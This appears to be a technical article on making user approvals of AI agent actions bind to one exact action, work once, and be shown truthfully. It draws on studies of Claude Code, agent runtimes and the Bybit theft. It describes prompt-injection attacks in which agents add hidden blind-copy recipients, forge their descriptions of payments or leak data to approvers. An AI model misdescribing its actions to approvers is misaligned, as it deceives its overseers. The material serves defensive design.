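
- the user who gave it
- the agent
- the session
- the tool
- a digest of the arguments
- the approved scope, such as a particular command or all commands with a certain beginning
- the expiry time

The token is a shared-key authentication code computed over these fields. Before each tool call, a separate checking program recomputes the code and refuses the call if no token matches.

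Wang sorted the failures into six classes and replayed 118 recorded runs to see which failures the token would have stopped. He tested the "tool" class in two ways.

| Class | What happened beyond the approval | Runs without the token | Runs with the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | An approved test command started a program that read another file | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Argument | An approved commit included an extra file | 9 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
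| Temporal | A rule from an earlier session applied in a new one | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Tool, different tool | The assistant tried to use an unapproved tool for network access | 0 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| Tool, same name | An approved command name started a different program | 20 of 20 | Not tested |
| Delegation | A helper agent used the main agent's approval | 18 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| Semantic | A command's description did not mention the file it touched | 2 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

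The token eliminated the delegation and temporal failures because the agent or session differed from the one on record. In six further live runs, three for each class, it blocked the unapproved call every time. It made almost no difference to the scope and argument failures, in which Claude Code usually ran exactly the approved command.

The temporal result is less clear than it looks from the numbers. Wang counted every use of a saved rule in a new session as a failure, but a user who chooses "always allow" may expect the rule to last. The tests also used an invented identifier for the earlier session, because Claude Code's saved rules don't record one.

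If the user has approved all commands that begin with "npm run test", the token's arguments field contains a digest of that rule, not of the command that eventually runs. With a rule like this, the token ties the user's standing approval to one agent and session, but not to one exact action.

### The commit that included an extra file

In one of Wang's scenarios, the user approved a single exact command, but the result still went beyond what the user had approved. Programmers use Git to record versions of their files. They first select, or "stage", the changes they want, then "commit" them to save a new version. A project can also contain hooks, which are small programs that Git runs automatically at certain moments.

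The user in this scenario had approved the command `git commit -m "wip"`, which saves the staged changes with the message "wip". The project had a hook that staged all changed files before every commit. A file of private notes had an edit that the user had not staged. When Claude Code ran the approved command, the hook staged the notes and Git saved them in the commit.

This happened in 9 of 20 runs (45 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 26 to 66 per cent). In eight of the nine, Claude Code used the approved command unchanged. In the ninth, it added a harmless request for a status report, and the token's stricter comparison would have stopped only that run.

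The 45 per cent figure measures how often Claude Code chose the approved wording. In ten of the other runs, it tried a narrower command that named only the file it had been working on, and its permission system refused because the text did not match the approval. In the remaining run, it did not try to commit anything. Every commit that went ahead included the extra file, so with this hook in place, the approval covered too little in every run where Claude Code used it.

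Comparing digests could not have helped, because the approved and executed commands were identical. Wang distinguishes the assistant's call from its effects in a particular environment. The command's arguments contain nothing about the hook.

Emails have the same limit. The service worker can confirm that it is sending report.txt only to boss@example.test. But if the user's mail service automatically copies every outgoing message to another account, sending the approved email also sends a copy there, even though the digest is correct.

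### Sandboxes and approvals of effects

A sandbox uses the operating system to limit what a program can read, change or contact, whatever commands the program receives. These limits also apply to any other programs it starts, which the approval check does not examine. A sandbox could therefore have stopped the test command in Wang's scope scenario from reading the extra file, if the developer had blocked access to that file.

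A sandbox would probably not have helped with the commit. Git needs permission to read the project's files and save new versions, and the hook used the same permission. A sandbox can keep a program inside the project, but it has no information about which files the user meant to save. For the email, a sandbox can restrict the assistant to the mail service but cannot control what that service does with a message.

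Approval checks and sandboxes complement each other. The third-party guide *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit* explains that Microsoft's toolkit works in the software layer around the agent, not in the operating system's core, and that the toolkit's documentation recommends running agents in separate containers, a common type of sandbox. The binding check controls which calls the agent makes, and the container limits the damage if a call does more than expected.

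Some products rely more heavily on the sandbox. Wang tried to repeat his study on OpenAI's Codex CLI and could find no separate approval for each call when the CLI ran without a user present. Once the operator had chosen a sandbox level, calls within that level appeared to run without further checks. He could not confirm whether OpenAI intended this or he had misconfigured the product.

The other possibility is to bind the approval to the command's effect. Wang considers two methods but tested neither. The software could compare the environment at approval with the environment at execution and ask again if a hook had appeared in between. This would not have caught his own cases, because the hook was there before the user approved the command. To catch those, the software would have to work out what the command will do in the current environment before asking for approval.

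This is feasible for some actions. Git identifies each saved version by a digest of its contents. A programming assistant could run the hook first, prepare the new version without saving it to the project's history, and show the user which files changed. The user would then approve that exact version, and the assistant would save it without running the hook again. The prompt would include the private notes, so the user could remove them. The same approach works for other systems that can prepare a change before making it final, such as many databases.

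Determining the effects of a command is much harder when it runs an arbitrary program. The developer would have to analyse the program in advance or run it in a disposable copy of the environment, where it might behave differently. Asking a language model to judge whether an effect is acceptable would reintroduce a check that persuasion can defeat.

An email can't be tested this way first, because the extension can't find out what the recipient's mail service will do with it without sending it. The extension can check the user's own account for rules that copy outgoing mail, if the mail service makes them available, and list the addresses that those rules copy mail to in the prompt. It can't check the forwarding rules for boss@example.test, because that account belongs to someone else.

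## Making an approval work only once

A digest check returns the same result every time it runs, so action binding can't stop the assistant from repeating an approved action unchanged. Suppose the user approves a payment of 100 euros to a plumber. The service worker finds that the payment matches the approval, and pays. If the assistant repeats the call, the digests match again and the service worker pays the plumber another 100 euros.

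An approval therefore needs three more properties:

- Freshness means that the approval belongs to this request, not to an earlier one that looked the same. A nonce provides this.
- Expiry means that the software refuses the approval after a set time.
- Single use means that the approval leads to at most one execution.

Expiry alone would not stop the second payment if it came within a minute of the first. If approvals were single-use but never expired, an unused one would stay valid indefinitely. For example, if the payment fails because the user is offline, and the user then pays the plumber in cash, the assistant could still use the approval a month later. Freshness matters when the same payment falls due every month, because November's and December's payments can have the same digest. Without a nonce, the software would either refuse December's payment as a repeat or accept November's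 approval for it.

Kodathala and colleagues confirmed that binding an approval to an action does not by itself make the approval single-use. They modelled their approval system in Tamarin, a program that looks for attacks on a protocol over any number of sessions. In the full model, each approval led to at most one execution. When they removed only the step that marks an approval as used, the executed action was still guaranteed to be the approved one, but was no longer guaranteed to happen only once.

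### Tokens against forged web requests

Websites already put unpredictable tokens in their pages to stop cross-site request forgery, in which another website forges a request from the user. In the example from MDN's *Cross-site request forgery (CSRF)*, the user signs in to a bank and then visits a page with a hidden form that sends the bank a request to transfer 1,000 to the attacker. The browser may attach the bank's session cookie, but the form lacks the token from the bank's own page, so the bank refuses the transfer.

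MDN points out that if the token changes every time, an attacker who learns an old one cannot replay it. Many sites don't change the token that often. Montana State University's *Cross-Site Request Forgery (CSRF)* requires a token unique to each session, which can accompany any number of transfers, and treats a new token for each request as optional.

Even a token that changes with every request isn't tied to an amount or a payee, so a script that reads it from the bank's page can attach it to any transfer. *Cross-Site Request Forgery*, a guide by a maintainer of software for the Go programming language, says the token replaces the problem of preventing forged requests with that of preventing the token from leaking. It adds that signing the token achieves nothing unless the signature ties it to a user.

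The guide now recommends checking the `Sec-Fetch-Site` header instead, in which the browser reports whether a request came from the same origin. All major browsers have supported it since 2023. Checking the header is easier for developers than adding a token to every form, but it does not identify the script that made the request or count how often a request succeeds. A token for an assistant's approval must also be tied to the action's digest, and the software must refuse the token after one use.

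### The life of a token

For the email to boss@example.test, the token is the nonce in the approval record. It goes through five steps:

1. **Issue.** When the assistant proposes the email, the service worker creates a random 128-bit token and stores it with the email. The status is "waiting".
2. **Approve.** The user clicks "Allow" in the side panel. The service worker changes the status to "approved" and sets an expiry time two minutes later.
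3. **Spend.** Just before sending, the service worker checks the record and changes the status to "spent" in one indivisible operation. It stops here if the status was not "approved" or the time has run out.
4. **Execute.** The service worker sends the stored email.
5. **Record.** It saves the mail service's reply and changes the status to "done".

Neither the web page nor the language model needs access to the token. In the system Kodathala and colleagues built, the agent receives only an identifier for the pending approval, and that identifier has no effect until the user agrees.

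If the token does have to travel through other programs, it must be too long to guess. Suppose an attacker could make 500 million guesses a second for the whole two minutes, or 60 billion guesses. There are 2<sup>128</sup>, or about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>, possible tokens, so the chance of success is

6 × 10<sup>10</sup> / 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> ≈ 1.8 × 10<sup>−28</sup>,

or about 2 in 10<sup>28</sup>.

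A six-digit code that a person types has only a million possible values. If the software cancels the code after the third wrong attempt, an attacker has a 3 in a million chance of guessing it, which is acceptable for many purposes. Without that limit, an attacker guessing at the speed above could try every code in two milliseconds. The software must also limit how many codes an attacker can request, because three guesses at each of 1,000 codes give the attacker about a 0.3 per cent chance of success.

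### Two requests arriving together

The assistant may start two helpers that both try to send the approved email. If each helper reads the status, sends the email, and only then writes "spent", both can read "approved" before either writes "spent", and the boss gets two copies.

The check and the change therefore have to be atomic, which means that no other request can get in between them. In a database, one conditional update does both:

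```
UPDATE approvals
SET    status = 'spent'
WHERE  token = t AND digest = d
AND    status = 'approved' AND expires > now
```

The database reports how many records a request changed. The request may send the email if it changed one record and must stop if it changed none.

An extension has to keep these records in permanent storage because Chrome stops idle service workers, which erases anything held only in their memory. IndexedDB, the browser's built-in database, is the better choice here because it can combine a read and a write in one transaction, while Chrome's basic storage functions for extensions do them in separate steps.

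### A crash between spending and sending

Atomic spending doesn't help if the program stops halfway through. The next table shows what the extension finds when it restarts.

| Where the program stopped | Status on restart | Has the email gone out? |
|---|---|---|
| Before spending the token | Approved | No |
| After spending the token, before contacting the mail service | Spent | No |
| After the mail service accepted the email, before its reply arrived | Spent | Yes |
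| After recording the reply | Done | Yes |

The status "Spent" does not show whether the email was sent. The extension can retry and risk sending the email twice, or give up and risk never sending it. Sending the email before spending the token does not avoid the problem, because a crash between the two steps would leave an approved token for an email that has already been sent.

*Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested both orders on 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed online resources. One version of each workflow acted and then saved its progress, while the other saved first. The researchers forced a failure between the two steps and let the software recover from its last saved state. They counted a recovery as incorrect if it repeated an action or skipped one that had never happened. Recovery was incorrect in 90 workflows when the software acted first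 and in 93 when it saved first.

Because the researchers placed every crash in the gap between the two steps, these figures don't measure how often such crashes happen in practice. But they show that a developer cannot solve the problem by choosing the right order. The order only affects which error is more likely, so the choice should depend on the action. For a payment, it is usually better to risk not acting, since the user can approve it again. For a reminder to take medicine, sending two messages is better than sending none. For the email to the boss, the extension should stop and tell the user that the email may or may not have been sent.

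### A retry after a lost reply

The extension can also lose the mail service's reply without crashing, for example if the connection drops. A retry is safe only if the action is idempotent, meaning that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a calendar entry to 3 p.m. is idempotent, but sending an email twice delivers two copies.

An idempotency key lets an extension retry a request without repeating the action. The extension sends a unique value with its request, and the service stores that value with the result. If another request arrives with the same key, the service returns the stored result instead of repeating the action. The extension can then retry after a crash or a lost reply without sending an email twice. This works only if the service supports such keys and keeps them long enough. Some payment services support them, but a developer can't assume that a mail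 service does. Without a key, the extension can check the user's Sent folder for the message before retrying.

The key must stay the same on every attempt, so it should be created and stored with the approval by ordinary program code, not by a language model, which may write a new one. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *ACRFence* with Claude Code, running on the open model Qwen3-32B and connected to a simulated bank that recognised duplicate transfers by their reference number. In all 10 trials where the researchers restored the agent to a point before the transfer, it made the transfer again with a new reference number, and the bank accepted it. Another 10 trials without a restore produced no duplicates.

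### A restored earlier state

Many agent programs save their state at intervals so that they can restore it after an error. Restoring an earlier state can also change a used token back to approved, even though the email it authorized has already been sent.

In five of the runtimes that Kodathala and colleagues audited, an approval that had already led to one execution led to another after the researchers rolled back the task's saved state. These were the OpenAI Agents SDK, LangGraph, Google ADK, Agno and Pydantic AI. Their approvals had no nonce or expiry of their own, so the only record that an approval had been used was in the state that was rolled back. CrewAI's check before a tool call and AutoGen's approval for running code both passed, because they request a new approval for every call.

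The OpenAI toolkit had passed the test for action binding, so a developer who checks only for binding could miss this flaw. Agno versions 3.0.9 and 3.0.10 ran an approved call again even without a rollback, but version 3.1.3 runs it only once unless someone restores an earlier state.

Signing a token does not stop it from being reused. Zheng and colleagues restored an agent to the moment after a manager had approved a deletion, and had it present the same signed, single-use token to delete a different customer's data. A server that checked only the signature accepted the token in both trials, while one that kept a list of used tokens refused it. Two trials are very few, but the result follows from the fact that a valid signature stays valid after the token is used.

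Wu and colleagues obtained two payments from one approval in a LangGraph workflow. The first payment went through, but a later part of the same step failed before the software saved its progress. On recovery, the workflow still had its approval and no record of the payment, so it paid again. The missing safeguard was an idempotency key that stayed the same across both attempts.

The researchers also restored saved states in 1,735 runs of ordinary benchmark tasks, across five agent systems. In 40 of them (2.3 per cent), an outside effect remained but the restored agent no longer had a record of it. Few of the tasks involved outside services, so the share could be much higher for an assistant that often sends email. Few studies address the problem. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep their memory between tasks, counts only 27 works with any rollback mechanism among the 435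 it covers.

An extension should keep its list of spent tokens outside anything that a rollback can restore, which rules out storing it with the saved conversation. Even a separate database in the browser is at risk if the user restores the whole browser profile from a backup, so for payments the list belongs on a server. A short expiry time also helps, because an approval in yesterday's backup will have expired, as long as the computer's clock is right.

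Zheng and colleagues propose keeping a log of irreversible actions and having a language model decide whether a call made after a restore repeats one of them. They have not built this. An attacker may be able to influence the model's judgement, so a fixed comparison of stored fields is preferable where the developer can write one.

### A new token for an old approval

Software can ensure that each token is used only once and still make the same payment twice. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 500-dollar transfer that the user has confirmed once. The software issues a token, the assistant uses it, and the transfer succeeds, but the reply gets lost, so the assistant requests the same transfer again. If the software tracks only tokens, it issues a new one because the second request comes without a used token. The assistant uses each token once,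 and the recipient gets 1,000 dollars.

Xu and colleagues call this semantic replay. Their solution is to count uses of the approval instead of uses of the token. They describe an approval by three things:

- the action identity σ, which covers the user, the operation, all its arguments and its target
- the confirmation event *e*, which stands for one decision by the user
- the approval budget *b*, which is the number of times the action may happen, usually one

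The software keeps a permanent record of each approval, called durable state, and allows only one record for each pair of σ and *e*. If the assistant repeats its request, it gets the existing record back and no additional budget. If the user wants to pay the same person twice, a second confirmation creates a new event and therefore a new record.

The action identity excludes the session, the task and the program doing the work. These can restrict where an approval is valid, but changing them does not create a new approval. An assistant that restarts in a new session or hands the job to a helper therefore still has the same budget.

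In the researchers' system, CapLease, each permitted use moves through three states: "issued", "prepared" and "committed". Preparing a use is the atomic step, like spending the token in the email example. It also fixes the idempotency key, which the software computes from the record's identifier, the use number and the tool name. After a crash, the software finds the prepared use and retries it with the same key. A user can withdraw an approval only before the use is prepared.

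The guarantee has the form

effects ≤ uses prepared ≤ uses issued ≤ *b*.

The database enforces the last two inequalities. The first holds only if the receiving service respects the idempotency key.

#### What the experiments found

The researchers first measured how often agents repeat a request. They gave models from three families 282 high-risk actions and made the outcome of each action uncertain in four ways, with three repetitions, for 10,152 runs. The agents made an equivalent request again in 4,036 runs, or 39.8 per cent. The rate was 58 per cent after a lost acknowledgement, 46 per cent after a timeout, 31 per cent after an ambiguous result, and 24 per cent after a restart or a handover to another agent.

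These rates apply only when something has already gone wrong, because the researchers deliberately made every outcome uncertain. Developers should expect retries after a timeout, since retrying is reasonable and can happen without an attacker.

A system that tracked only tokens refused the old token every time but issued a new one for each of the 4,036 repeated requests. CapLease allowed none of the repeats. The researchers also built a version that kept the same records on a server and gave the assistant only a reference to them. This version did equally well, so the protection comes from the durable record, not the format of the token.

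The comparison with SUDP, an existing design, is the most useful for developers because SUDP already ties each single-use grant to one exact operation. In 282 test workflows, SUDP blocked every attempt to use the same grant twice. But it allowed every repeat of an operation under a new grant, because it kept no record that both grants came from the same confirmation.

Xu and colleagues then stopped and restarted CapLease at twelve points in the process, over 12,000 test runs. No approval exceeded its budget, and actions were repeated only when the receiving service ignored the key. The three steps took 0.92 milliseconds on average, too short a time for a user to notice.

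Some of these results follow from the designs. A system that never looks for an earlier approval will always issue a new token, and a database that forbids duplicate records will never contain them. The crash tests are stronger evidence, because errors in recovery code are easy to make and hard to spot from the design.

#### What the guarantee assumes

CapLease relies on a database that never returns to an earlier state, so the developer can protect against rollback in one place outside the agent. However, carelessly restoring that database would make used approvals valid again.

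Making an approval work only once also depends on each user decision always producing the same confirmation event. If the side panel reloads and assigns a new identifier to the same click, the user has in effect approved two payments.

The software must also recognise the same action when the assistant writes it differently. In a test with 324 pairs of equivalent calls, a simple comparison failed to match 13.9 per cent of the pairs, and rules written for each tool failed to match 0.9 per cent. The rules wrongly matched none of 324 pairs with different effects. Finally, someone has to label the tools correctly. When the researchers marked tools with side effects as read-only, unsafe actions ran in 9,302 of 9,584 security tests.

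Refusing a repeat can leave the assistant stuck, so the refusal should include a reason. On 100 tasks under attack, agents safely completed 9 when the software only refused, 37 when it returned structured feedback, and 55 when it also guided them in making a new plan.

An extension that asks the user before issuing every token is less exposed to semantic replay, because a repeated request produces another prompt instead of another email. But the user may assume the first attempt failed and click "Allow" again. The service worker has a record of the earlier approval and can add a warning to the prompt: "You approved an identical email 40 seconds ago, and it may already have gone out."

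## Showing the person what will actually happen

Software can tie an approval to one exact action, accept it only once, and still do something the user never meant to allow if the prompt misrepresents the action. Designers of digital signatures call the missing requirement "what you see is what you sign", meaning that signers must see exactly what their signature covers. An assistant must likewise show the user exactly what an approval permits.

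Suppose a hostile web page misleads the assistant before it proposes the email. The assistant's call lists boss@example.test as the recipient and collector@example.test as a blind copy. The service worker stores the whole call and computes its digest, then shows a prompt containing the assistant's own description: "Send report.txt to boss@example.test." The user clicks "Allow". The digest matches, the token is unused, and the email goes to both addresses. The digest check would catch a blind copy added after approval, but this one was already in the call when the service worker computed the digest.

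Kodathala and colleagues found the same gap in their formal model. When the person decided based on the agent's description, the signature still matched the executed action and each approval still worked only once, but the person might have agreed to a different action. In the attack the Tamarin program found, the agent described a payment of 5 to Alice while requesting a payment of 500 to an attacker.

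### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, attackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit by showing its staff one transaction and having them sign another. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea (*North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack*, 2025). According to Bybit (2025), it happened during a routine transfer out of a cold wallet, a store of funds normally kept offline. At least three authorised people had to sign each transfer, using a website called Safe{Wallet}.

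The Safe team found that the attackers got in through a Safe developer's computer (Safe Ecosystem Foundation, 2025), so they never had to break into Bybit. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* quotes investigators at Sygnia, who found that the signers' browsers had loaded an altered script from Safe's cloud storage.

Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, worked out from that script what happened when somebody signed:

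1. The website showed the transfer that Bybit intended.
2. When the signer went to sign, the script replaced the transfer with a different transaction and sent that to the signer's wallet, the program or device that holds the signing key.
3. The signer approved the request, and the wallet signed the replacement.
4. The script put the original details back, kept the new signature, and passed both on for the other signers.

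The replacement gave the attackers control of the cold wallet. Every signature was valid for exactly the transaction that ran, and the transaction ran once. Requiring three signatures did not help either, because all the signers relied on the same altered website.

The signers had another chance to notice the change on their hardware wallets, but not a good one. Some hardware wallets display the fields of a request, while others ask the owner to sign without seeing them. Even the displayed fields were hard to interpret. The important part was a long string of hexadecimal digits, next to an operation-type code that had changed from 0 to 1. Bybit had signed a legitimate type 1 transaction in January, so the new code could have looked normal. According to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, Bybit's chief executive said that the website had looked correct and that he had not checked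 the data on his hardware wallet. His account fits what Rivas and colleagues had inferred from the code.

Rivas and colleagues confirmed that Safe's server now rejects a signature that doesn't match the transaction details submitted with it. They also argue that Bybit could have used a simpler wallet contract that allowed only the transfers it needed, which would have let signers read each request in plain terms. Narrow tools would help users of AI assistants in the same way. A prompt for `send_email` can display the recipient, subject and attachment, while a prompt for a tool that runs any script can show only a block of code, which most users can't check.

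### Two prompts for the same email

At Bybit, the attackers controlled the code that drew the screen. In many assistants, a misled model can do similar damage because the software lets it write the prompt. A narrated prompt of this kind might read:

```
The assistant wants to:
Send report.txt to boss@example.test with the subject "Weekly report".

[Deny]  [Allow]
```

A trusted prompt comes from ordinary program code that reads the stored action and fills in a fixed template. For the same email it might read:

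```
SEND EMAIL TO 2 RECIPIENTS

To:           "boss@example.test"
Blind copy:   "collector@example.test"   (first email to this address)
From:         the account at mail.example.test
Subject:      "Weekly report"
Text:         "The report is attached."
Attachment:   report.txt   [open]

The assistant's description (unchecked, may be false)   [show]

[Deny]  [Allow]
```

Kodathala and colleagues gave a pair of prompts like these to 15 current language models acting as approvers. The email was the same in both prompts, but all 15 models accepted the narrated version and refused the trusted one. One model accepted the narrated version because "The action matches the user's request exactly", and refused the trusted one because the user had never asked for a copy to collector@example.test.

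A description can leave out part of what a command does even when no attacker is involved. Wang treats this as a separate problem from binding, since a user can misunderstand what they are approving even if the software applies the approval correctly. He measured the problem with an automated score of how fully a description covered its command, so his results don't show whether a person would have been misled.

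A trusted prompt is harder to build when the assistant works by clicking on a web page, because the click contains no recipient or attachment. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) addresses this with an experimental browser. Just before the click, the browser's code finds the page element the assistant has chosen, reads the form's destination and field values, and builds the prompt from them. This would be better than relying on the button's label, which LayerX's researchers changed to get Claude to share a file. Using the mail service's programming interface is safer still, because page scripts cannot alter what it sends.

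### How much a trusted prompt helps against forged descriptions

Kodathala and colleagues tested forged descriptions on the 609 AgentDojo attack cases. The agent claimed to be doing what the user had asked while it requested the attacker's action. The approver was a program that compared whatever the prompt showed with the user's task.

| Prompt | Share of attacks that succeeded | 95 per cent interval |
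|---|---|---|
| Written by the agent | 0.54 | 0.42 to 0.65 |
| Built from the stored action | 0.03 | 0.00 to 0.11 |

The remaining 0.03 came entirely from actions that the system's rules allowed without asking, such as fetching a web page, so no prompt could have stopped them. This figure is a best case because the approver was so thorough. In a separate set of scripted attacks, a simulated approver that read only prominent details accepted 10 per cent of forged descriptions with the trusted prompt and all of them with the narrated one.

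The benefit depends on the approver using the trusted part of the prompt. When the simulated approver believed the agent's description, attacks succeeded 54% of the time with either prompt, because the trusted one still displayed the agent's text in a box marked untrusted. Removing the box reduced the rate to 5%.

Leaving out details also let more attacks succeed. One version of the system showed only the payee and the amount, as a banking app might, although the approval still covered every argument. When descriptions were truthful and the approver read only prominent details, attacks succeeded 20% of the time with this version and 6% with the full prompt. The shorter prompt didn't show an email's text or any extra recipients, so an injected email could do harm through either.

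### Language models as approvers

Some products let a language model approve actions in place of the user, so tests on models are direct evidence about those products. Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 models from nine vendors on 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests that came close to looking suspicious. They presented each request in three forms: the agent's description alone, the trusted prompt with the description in an untrusted box, and the trusted prompt alone. Each model judged every form of every request four times, for a total of 6,120 decisions.

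The models refused 30 per cent of the attacks when given only the description, and 98 per cent when given the trusted prompt. Every model improved, and the weakest went from 13 to 90 per cent.

The low figure is weak evidence about the models' judgement, because the agent's descriptions often showed no sign of the attack. In some cases the description of an attack was identical to that of a harmless request, so no approver could have told them apart. The models caught every hidden recipient, forged description and piece of padded text when they read the trusted prompt, but none when they read the agent's description. They did catch 96 per cent of lookalike web addresses from the description, because the agent repeated the suspicious address in it. With the trusted prompt, the models did worst on attacks that substituted a visible but plausible value, refusing 88 per cent of them.

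The untrusted box misled the simulated approver that believed the agent, but not the models. Removing the box changed at most 2 of any model's 34 decisions in the paired comparison.

#### Why the models refused harmless requests

No model refused a harmless request when given only the description, but with the trusted prompt the models refused 16 per cent of harmless requests, ranging from zero to 39 per cent depending on the model.

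Most of these refusals came from the test's design. To avoid using real content, the researchers had written placeholders such as "<report placeholder>" in place of message text. The trusted prompt displayed the placeholder, but the description did not. In 88 of the 103 refusals, the stated reason was that the message contained a placeholder instead of the report. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2 per cent.

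Placeholders could also have inflated the share of attacks caught, but not by much. If every refusal of an attack that mentioned a placeholder counted as a miss, the models would still have caught 92 per cent of attacks.

The 16 per cent figure is therefore a poor estimate of what users would experience, but fuller prompts do give approvers more to object to, including unfamiliar but harmless details. The developer should show the email's text as the recipient will see it, not as raw data.

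For a product with automatic approval, the experiment supports having the reviewing model decide from the complete action and the user's original request, not from the assistant's summary. The test set was small, though, and a new attack could be more effective than the ones tested.

### Rules for a trusted prompt

The prompt in the researchers' system follows six rules. With small changes they would suit the side panel of a browser extension.

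- Show what type each value has, for example by putting text in quotation marks. The setting `true` and the word "true" look the same without them, but a tool may treat them differently.
- List every recipient, account, file and web address that the action affects, and put them all in the title. If the title named only the first recipient, a blind copy could sit further down where few people look. The system also marks recipients that the user has never dealt with before.
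- Mark invisible and unusual characters. A long run of blank characters can push the harmful end of a value off the screen, and some control characters change the order in which text appears. The prompt can replace the run with a note such as "400 blank characters". It should also shorten very long values, warn that it has done so, and offer a button to show the rest.
- Keep the assistant from choosing the labels. An argument named "Verified by your bank" would otherwise look like part of the prompt. With a closed schema, the developer writes all the labels. For a tool without one, the researchers put argument names in a separate section, each with a fixed prefix.
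- Warn when a command contains program code for another program to run, because the command's name reveals little about what that code does.
- Hide the assistant's description until the user asks for it, and label it untrusted. It may usefully explain why the assistant wants to act, but it is not evidence of what the action will do.

The researchers also require that two different actions never produce the same prompt. Otherwise a user could not tell from the prompt whether they were approving a harmless action or a harmful one. They check this with an automated test that compares prompts for different actions. A developer could pass such a test by printing the action's digest on every prompt, but hardly anyone would notice a change in a string of random-looking characters, so the difference has to appear in words or numbers that a person would read.

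In a product for many countries, the rule about unusual characters has to accept more than Latin letters. Otherwise, every email in Greek or Japanese will be full of warnings, which users will learn to ignore.

A prompt can use plain sentences as long as they come from fixed templates. If a language model summarises the action instead, an attacker may be able to influence that model through the email's text.

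### MCP elicitation and OpenClaw's prompt

A developer who uses an existing approval feature may get very little of this. Elicitation is the part of MCP through which a tool's server asks the user a question. Kodathala and colleagues tested its form mode, in which the server writes a message and the user's application displays it. The MCP software passed every message on unchanged, with three results:

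- A message of 521 characters, 450 of them blank, reached the application exactly as the server had written it.
- Text that imitated trusted labels also arrived unchanged, while the tool paid a different account from the one displayed.
- Two payments, one of 10 and one of 10,000 to another account, produced identical requests. Both went through after the user's side accepted.

A careful application could fix the first problem by marking the blank characters, but not the third, because the request lacked the information that distinguished the two payments. The MCP specification already tells developers to use a separate URL mode for sensitive questions, which keeps those questions out of the application. These results are therefore a reason not to use form mode to approve payments or emails, but they do not apply to every use of MCP.

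OpenClaw did better. Its prompt in version 2026.10.3 makes invisible characters visible, limits the length of what it shows, and hides passwords and other secrets. This is an improvement on earlier in the year, when OpenClaw showed approvers only part of a command. However, the good result covers only hidden and padded text, because the researchers judged the tests for false labels and identical prompts not applicable to OpenClaw. They also read the code without running it.

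Google's payment protocol, AP2, has sound binding but a weak display. The signed approval identifies a merchant by its ID, but the sample approval screen shows a name the merchant chooses, with no limit on length. Two merchants can therefore look the same to the user. The money would go to the merchant whose ID the user signed, even if the user had a different one in mind.

Of the agent runtimes the researchers audited, none of those with structured arguments includes a finished prompt that follows all these rules, so developers have to build one themselves.

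### What people notice

None of these experiments shows how well people check a prompt, because the approvers were all simulations or language models. Two other groups have tested people.

#### Approving an agent's actions

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse an agent's proposed actions. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt and made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

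| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| A short description | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) |
| The exact arguments | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) |
| The arguments, the user's instructions and a full log in time order | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) |

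People approved fewer unsafe requests as the prompt became more informative, and refused only a few more harmless ones. Even with the best prompt, they approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. The benefit of rearranging the facts is uncertain. After adjustment, the last two prompts differed by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse.

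The researchers recruited unpaid volunteers through social media and did not register their analysis in advance. Participants also saw an unsafe request half the time, far more often than most users would. People who rarely see an attack may well be less alert, so real users could approve a larger share of unsafe requests.

The 43.3 per cent and the models' results don't show that models are much better approvers. In two thirds of the unsafe requests in this study, the exact arguments looked harmless, and the problem lay in an earlier step. In the researchers' example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals of some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the individual invoice rows into report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, so the user would see nothing wrong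 even in a prompt that followed every display rule.

The fourth kind of prompt is meant for such cases. It repeats the user's original restriction word for word, lists the exact action, and adds one sentence about the result, in this case that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and sending it would give them to the auditor. It also links to the recorded steps behind that sentence. The user still has to decide whether the result violates the restriction, because the prompt gives no verdict. When the violation depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 requests with this prompt, the same number as with the log.

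#### Signing with a cryptocurrency wallet

Cryptocurrency users face decisions like those at Bybit, usually with less money at stake. Qin and Duan (2026), in *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, surveyed 50 of them about what they check before signing. Most said they checked the amount (78 per cent) and the recipient's address (71 per cent), but few looked at details such as the expiry time. Most (64 per cent) mainly trusted a familiar wallet or brand.

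The researchers then showed 30 people simulated signing requests, and the participants could hardly tell the dangerous ones from the normal ones. They were willing to sign an ordinary spending request 43.3 per cent of the time, a suspicious contract 43.3 per cent of the time, and a phishing request 40 per cent of the time.

In a final experiment with 128 people, Qin and Duan compared an ordinary wallet with one that decoded each request into plain language and pointed out risks. People using the second wallet identified risky requests more accurately and found the task less demanding. This supports translating stored data into plain language, but an assistant's users may gain less because most emails are less cryptic than wallet requests.

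For the email prompt, the survey suggests putting recipients first, since many people check them. The title should include blind-copied recipients. Anything else that could do harm needs a warning near the top, because users may not read as far as the details.

#### Where the consequence comes from

Software can warn a user about a consequence only if it has worked out that consequence correctly. The system that Hossain and colleagues built records which files the agent reads and writes, and assumes that a new file may contain something from every file that went into it. In a separate test without participants, it detected 89.2 per cent of 120 violations. For each one it missed, a user would have seen an accurate prompt with no warning. The system can also report that its records are incomplete, which it distinguishes from finding nothing wrong.

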